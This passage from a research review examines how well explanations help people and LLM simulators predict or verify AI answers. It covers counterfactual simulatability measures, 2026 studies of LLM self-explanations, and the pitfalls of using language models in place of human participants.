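| House finch | House finch | Rejects the label | The person knew the bird but didn't expect the error |
| House finch | House finch | Accepts the label | The person identified the bird correctly, then gave way to the classifier |
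| Purple finch | Purple finch | Accepts the label | The person made the same mistake before seeing the label |

An ordinary verification test would record both of the last two people as cases of over-trust, although only the first changed their mind because of the label. Single answers can still mislead because people guess, so researchers should compare how often each pattern occurs with and without heatmaps.

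Earlier stages can change later answers. Someone who has just predicted that the classifier will answer "purple finch" may have that name in mind when deciding what the bird is. Prices may have had a similar effect in the apartment experiments. Hiding earlier answers would help, and having half of the participants make their own decisions before predicting the classifier's would let researchers see whether the order affects the results.

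The decision stage probably has a larger effect on verification, because it turns the last stage into an answer-first design. When students in Cohen and colleagues' study disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own answer, but only 36% of the time when they were most confident. By the third stage, participants have also already seen every photograph twice. Their over-trust rate is therefore likely to be lower than that of people who see the label immediately.

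To measure this, the study needs two more groups that complete the same training and then only the verification stage, one with heatmaps and one without. Suppose over-trust in these groups is 60% with heatmaps and 50% without, compared with 35% and 33% in the groups that complete all three stages. Heatmaps would then raise over-trust by 10 percentage points when people see the label immediately, but by only 2 when they have already made their own decision.

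Such a comparison needs many participants. In Le and colleagues' experiment, over-trust rates varied between people with a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, a study would need about 76 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point effect, and about 240 per group for the same chance of detecting that the effect is 8 points smaller after the earlier stages. A team that can't recruit almost 1,000 people could run only the two groups that match how its product will show the label.

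## Language models as explainers and as substitute participants

In some simulation tests, language models now serve as both explainer and participant. One model explains its own answers (called self-explanations), and an LLM simulator reads the explanations and predicts what the first model will answer next. Without human participants, thousands of trials can cost a few dollars. But these tests measure how language models use explanations, so researchers need separate evidence to show that people use them in the same way.

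### Why researchers ask about altered questions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* prompted language models to end every explanation with "So the answer is", followed by yes or no. In forward simulation, participants could predict the model's answer by copying the last word. Removing the last sentence would rarely hide the answer, because the reasoning usually implies it. For example, if a model reasons that Aristotle died more than two thousand years before anyone built a laptop, its answer to "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is obviously no.

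Counterfactual simulation avoids this kind of leakage because participants have already seen the answer to the original question, so an explanation that reveals it does no harm.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed two measures for this task. After reading the explanation, a reader either expects a particular answer to the altered question or can't tell what the model would say. Questions of the second kind are unsimulatable and don't count. For the others,

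precision = questions on which the reader's expectation matches the model's answer ÷ all simulatable questions

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of simulatable questions

Generality is high when the explanation lets the reader predict answers to very different questions.

Suppose a model says that house finches eat sunflower seeds and explains, "Birds with short, thick beaks eat seeds, and house finches have such beaks." A researcher tries four altered questions.

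| Altered question | What the reader expects | What the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do purple finches eat sunflower seeds? | Yes | Yes |
| Do hawfinches eat sunflower seeds? | Yes | Yes |
| Do puffins eat sunflower seeds? | Yes, because their beaks are short and thick | No |
| Do house finches migrate? | Can't tell | Not counted |

Precision is two out of three, or 67%. If the two finch questions have a similarity of 0.9 and each has a similarity of 0.6 to the puffin question, the average is 0.7 and generality is 0.3. A more cautious explanation, "House finches eat most seeds", would let the reader predict answers only to questions about house finches and other seeds. Its precision might be 100%, but with an average similarity of 0.9, its generality would be only 0.1. A model can raise its precision by giving narrower explanations, which is a good reason to report both measures.

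*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted precision to longer texts, where a reader can't predict one exact output. The reader instead infers a set of possible outputs, and precision is how often the actual output is in that set.

Neither measure shows whether the explanation helped. Even without reading anything about beaks, most people would expect a model to say that purple finches eat seeds. Mayne and colleagues therefore report the simulation gain, as do the other 2026 studies of self-explanations described below.

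### Gains from zero to 31 points

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) found that ordinary self-explanations did not help LLM simulators, while a study from January found average gains of up to 31 points.

| Study | What the model explained | Who predicted | Gain in simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Yes-or-no answers about general facts | 28 people | 2 points |
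| The same study | The same kind of answers | Two LLM simulators | About 15 and 31 points |
| Mayne and colleagues | Mostly decisions about records, such as patients' | Five LLM simulators | 3.8 to 10.8 points |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | Answers about a passage of text | One LLM simulator | 2.8 to 24.0 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Unexpected behaviour in open-ended replies | Five LLM simulators | None |

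The only human result in the table is also one of the smallest. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of 50 questions and were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. With about 700 predictions in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. Practice could also account for some of it, because the volunteers made the predictions without explanations first.

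Their confidence changed much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their written reasons show how an explanation can raise confidence without improving a prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would call police officers' work dangerous, and predicted wrongly.

How the researchers altered the questions affected people's accuracy far more than the explanations did. Without explanations, people predicted 82% of the answers correctly when the alteration changed a word, such as "all" to "some". They predicted only 36% correctly, worse than guessing, when the alteration reversed an assumption, for example by turning a question about the king of France into one about a France with a president and no king.

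The LLM simulators' gains look much larger, but the scoring explains most of the difference. Simulators could reply that they were unable to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose yes or no. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and predicted its answers to questions that GPT-4 had altered:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
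|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 57% | 91% |
| Correct, all questions | 48% | 81% |
| Correct, attempted questions only | 84% | 88% |

Accuracy on all questions rose by 33 points, but accuracy on attempted questions rose by only 4. The explanations mainly led the simulator to answer more questions. On the questions that people also answered, the human and model predictions matched about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

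### Help that is not specific to the model

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a June paper by the same two researchers, compares self-explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced an answer. It uses 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. Three small language models answered both questions and explained their answer to the first. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to the second. The table gives the range across the three models.

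| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| Most influential sentence of the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 points |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Attributions rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

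A fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence worked much better than smoother prose based on the attributions, so fluency evidently wasn't what helped. Step-by-step reasoning helped far more than justifications written afterwards, although the January study had found the two about equally useful. Reasoning about a passage probably contains more that is relevant to a second question about it.

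Reasoning from Llama 3, one of the three models, raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy in predicting Llama 3 by 24.0 points. The same reasoning raised its accuracy in predicting the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters as much. The gain from reasoning therefore does not mean that GPT-5 mini had learned how a particular model reasons.

One example suggests why. For a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, GPT-5 mini at first expected the model to give a date. After seeing the reasoning, which noted that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. GPT-5 mini had learned a fact about the passage, and any model that read the passage carefully would also have given no answer.

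Mayne and colleagues ran a similar check in their study of 18 models. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. On their normalized scale, where 100% means that explanations remove every prediction error, models in the GPT-5 family scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Self-explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged self-knowledge. The advantage is statistically clear but small, since around nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasons that another model could supply.

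Their results are still the best evidence that self-explanations can help with prediction. The gains appeared for all 18 models and came from 7,000 pairs of realistic cases. But the averages hide serious failures. On about 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

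### Explaining behaviour that nobody expected

Karvonen and colleagues looked for behaviour that is hard to explain. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, pick out surprising replies. For each of these replies, this second model edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the surprising behaviour still occurred.

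In one case, the names of two inputs misled Google's Gemma 3 about what the code `randomNum(10, 2)` returns. Its replies usually put the result between 2 and 9, but the code gives values from 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 replies when the inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

An LLM simulator judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had shifted it by 15 or less. Many edits in the "no" group had seemed promising to the investigator, so simulators couldn't dismiss them as absurd.

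Self-explanations from two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, did not help any of the five simulators. The researchers then trained both models on the investigators' reports to name the causes of their behaviour and the edits that would change it. The trained models' explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. They helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate. The stronger simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, so an explanation could improve their accuracy only a little, while a misleading one could reduce it more.

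Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the kinds of task differ, which seems likely. If a model's explanation is that a patient's age decided its diagnosis, a simulator can apply that directly to a similar patient of a different age. To explain the mistake in the code, Gemma would have had to identify the misleading names as the cause, and a model able to do that might not have made the mistake. Selecting for surprising behaviour also removes the cases where the obvious explanation is right. The August result therefore shows only that self-explanations fail on difficult cases.

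Training has produced better results on narrower tests. Hase and Potts trained models to give reasoning more faithful to how they reach their answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method gained 35 points when the prompt contained a planted hint but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. A planted hint is the one obvious candidate for the cause of the model's answer, so the model only has to learn when to mention it.

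Karvonen and colleagues also found that models can learn more reliably to predict whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. After training, both Qwen models answered this yes-or-no question much better, even for kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. The improvement did not seem to depend on self-knowledge. When Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about both models, each predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself.

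### One set of explanations, two tasks

*Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) used both of the main tasks, while most studies of language models as explainers use only one. Plan-of-SQLs, the paper's system, answers a question about a table by writing a plan in plain language and turning each step into a command in SQL, a database query language. The explanation shows the steps and highlights the table cells each one used.

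They compared it with three earlier methods. Text-to-SQL writes a single, often complicated command. DATER picks out a smaller table and checks facts against it. Chain-of-Table applies a series of named operations, such as selecting rows. The main test used TabFact, a collection of true and false statements about tables.

For forward simulation, 32 computer science students saw the table, the statement and the explanation, and predicted whether the system would answer "true" or "false". They gave about 200 responses per method. Only language models did the verification task.

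| Method | Students' simulation accuracy | Five model judges' verification accuracy | System's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | 83.7% | 50–75% | 65% |
| DATER | 86.5% | 55–78% | 78% or 81% |
| Chain-of-Table | 84.3% | 60–79% | 80% or 84% |
| Plan-of-SQLs | 93.0% | 72–80% | 78% or 83% |

The last column covers the full test set of 2,024 statements. Where it gives two figures, the first is for a system built on GPT-3.5 and the second for one built on GPT-4o mini. If the test items were typical of that set, the column provides a benchmark for both tasks. It is the verification score for accepting every answer, and the simulation score for a student who ignores the explanation, works out whether the statement is true and gives that as the prediction.

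By this benchmark, the students' 84.3% with Chain-of-Table is weak evidence that they used the explanations, because careful students could have scored about the same by reading the table. The 93.0% with Plan-of-SQLs is much stronger. To reach it, students must have correctly predicted at least about 60% of the system's wrong answers, even if they predicted every right one. That fits the design, since anyone who carries out the steps will normally arrive at the system's answer. (When a command failed, as happened for about 3% of the statements, a language model answered directly instead.)

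The steps convey how the system reached its answer, so this isn't label leakage in the strict sense. But the students never had to predict answers to new questions without an explanation, so their scores don't show that they had learned how the system behaves. They also chose which method to view, and each gave at least ten responses. The 6.5-point lead over DATER would be barely statistically significant even if the responses were independent, and the real uncertainty is larger.

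The verification results are less impressive. All five judges scored highest with Plan-of-SQLs, but when the system was built on GPT-3.5, three of them would have done better by accepting every answer. When it was built on GPT-4o mini, all five would have. On WikiTQ, a harder collection of questions, the judges scored 72% to 74% with Plan-of-SQLs, much better than the 55% or 59% they would have scored by accepting every answer. No condition showed the judges an answer without an explanation, so some of this success may come from the judges working out the answers themselves.

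Plan-of-SQLs helped students reproduce the system's answers, including many of the wrong ones. A student who follows a faulty plan step by step could notice the missing condition, or could reach the wrong answer and feel surer of it. Without a verification test on the same students, we don't know which happens more often, and that would have been the most useful result from human participants.

### ConSim: simulators that already know the task

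*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi et al., 2025) used LLM simulators to compare explanation methods at a scale impractical for human studies. It tested 24,560 combinations of data, classifier, explanation method and other settings with GPT-4o mini as the simulator, for about $7.

The explanations were concept-based. Such methods divide a classifier's internal activity into patterns, called concepts, and describe each one, for instance with the words that activate it most strongly. One of the classifiers read short biographies and named the person's profession. Each test had three phases:

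1. In the initial phase, the simulator read a description of the task and, in some conditions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it saw examples with the classifier's predicted labels and sometimes the concepts behind each one. Some conditions skipped this phase.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicted labels for new examples without explanations.

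Explanations made no detectable difference when the simulator had the real class names. GPT-4o mini could infer "surgeon" directly from a biography without using the concepts. The researchers therefore ran other tests in which "surgeon" became "Class_0". In these tests, explanations clearly helped, and the rankings of the methods were similar across three simulators.

In September 2026, a team with the same first author, Poché, published a critique of this approach, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. The paper extended the tests to word highlights and written reasons, and used four newer simulators. With real class names, three of the four gained a little from explanations, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern.

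The most revealing condition contained no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, only the task and the class names. Simulation accuracy still exceeded 70% on several datasets. Half of the test labels were wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true label would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, it had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

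Balancing right and wrong labels doesn't prevent this, because the simulator and the classifier make many of the same mistakes. Some biographies of surgeons probably read like those of other physicians, and both systems misjudge them in the same way. A balanced test therefore still needs a group without explanations.

The quality of the explanations also seemed to barely affect the simulators. One method's main concept for "dentist" was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", listed as evidence against that class, while another's was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified", listed as evidence for it. Yet simulation accuracy on a set of dentists, physicians and surgeons was 71.2% with both methods, averaged over the three types of prompt with explanations. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier, even when the simulator disagreed with it, generally lowered the simulator's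 scores.

Poché and colleagues do not conclude that simulators ignore explanations, and the data support that caution. Explanations helped most clearly when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, so the simulators could use them to some extent. The four simulators were also small and did no step-by-step reasoning. More capable ones might follow explanations better, but they would know more about the tasks and could benefit even less from the explanations.

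Hiding the class names creates a different shortcut, which the researchers demonstrated with the class-naming "explanations" mentioned earlier. For "Class_0", these listed only the concept "surgeon", which doesn't show how the classifier decides, yet they outperformed every real concept method. With Class_0 identified as surgeon, the simulator could go back to classifying the biographies itself.

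This result casts doubt on the earlier rankings from tests with hidden class names. A method that describes a concept as "Dentistry, teeth" may do well partly because those words reveal the class name. Deleting class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because synonyms and related words reveal them too. The critique recommends including the class-naming "explanation" in every test with hidden names, as a baseline that real methods should beat. It also recommends using more of the classifier's mistakes, several simulators, and tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

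### What LLM simulators can replace

LLM simulators are well suited to finding flaws in a test before people take part. The critique of *ConSim* exposed two shortcuts that might have ruined an expensive human study. Researchers can use the same approach to check how often "same as before" is the right answer, whether an explanation leaks the label, and how well someone could do without an explanation.

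Language models can also help screen explanations, though a low score is not enough to reject one. If a capable simulator reads a whole explanation and its predictions do not improve, the explanation may be uninformative, or the simulator may already have had the information it contains. A layperson who has never heard of D.D.S. degrees could learn something from the dentist concept that a language model could not.

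Sometimes the intended reader of an explanation is a language model. Mayne and colleagues are interested in self-explanations partly because some safety methods rely on overseeing a model's written reasoning. If another model oversees that reasoning, an LLM simulator is a more realistic participant than a person.

Researchers usually justify using simulators in place of people by how often the two agree. Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues found that students and the best-matching model agreed on 90.6% of the Plan-of-SQLs items. But both were usually right about the same true-or-false answers, and two predictors with accuracies of 93% and 91% would agree about 85% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. For the other three methods, agreement was between 71% and 83%. These figures are only limited evidence that the same explanations mislead both models and people.

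People and models that agree on single items may still rank explanation methods differently. *ConSim* acknowledges that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods as its simulators did. A team could check by having people test a few of the methods, ideally some that the simulators ranked high and some that they ranked low.

Human over-trust is the hardest thing to reproduce with a language model. In the experiments described earlier, people's acceptance of wrong answers depended on how much effort it took to check them and how much money was at stake. A language model isn't short of time and doesn't get bored. It can still accept wrong answers, but the rate depends on the model. With the same Text-to-SQL explanations, verification accuracy ranged from 50% with GPT-4 to 75% with Llama 3.1, and those scores don't show whether either model judges like a busy accountant. Researchers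 still need to test accountants to find out how often they would accept a wrong answer about a table.
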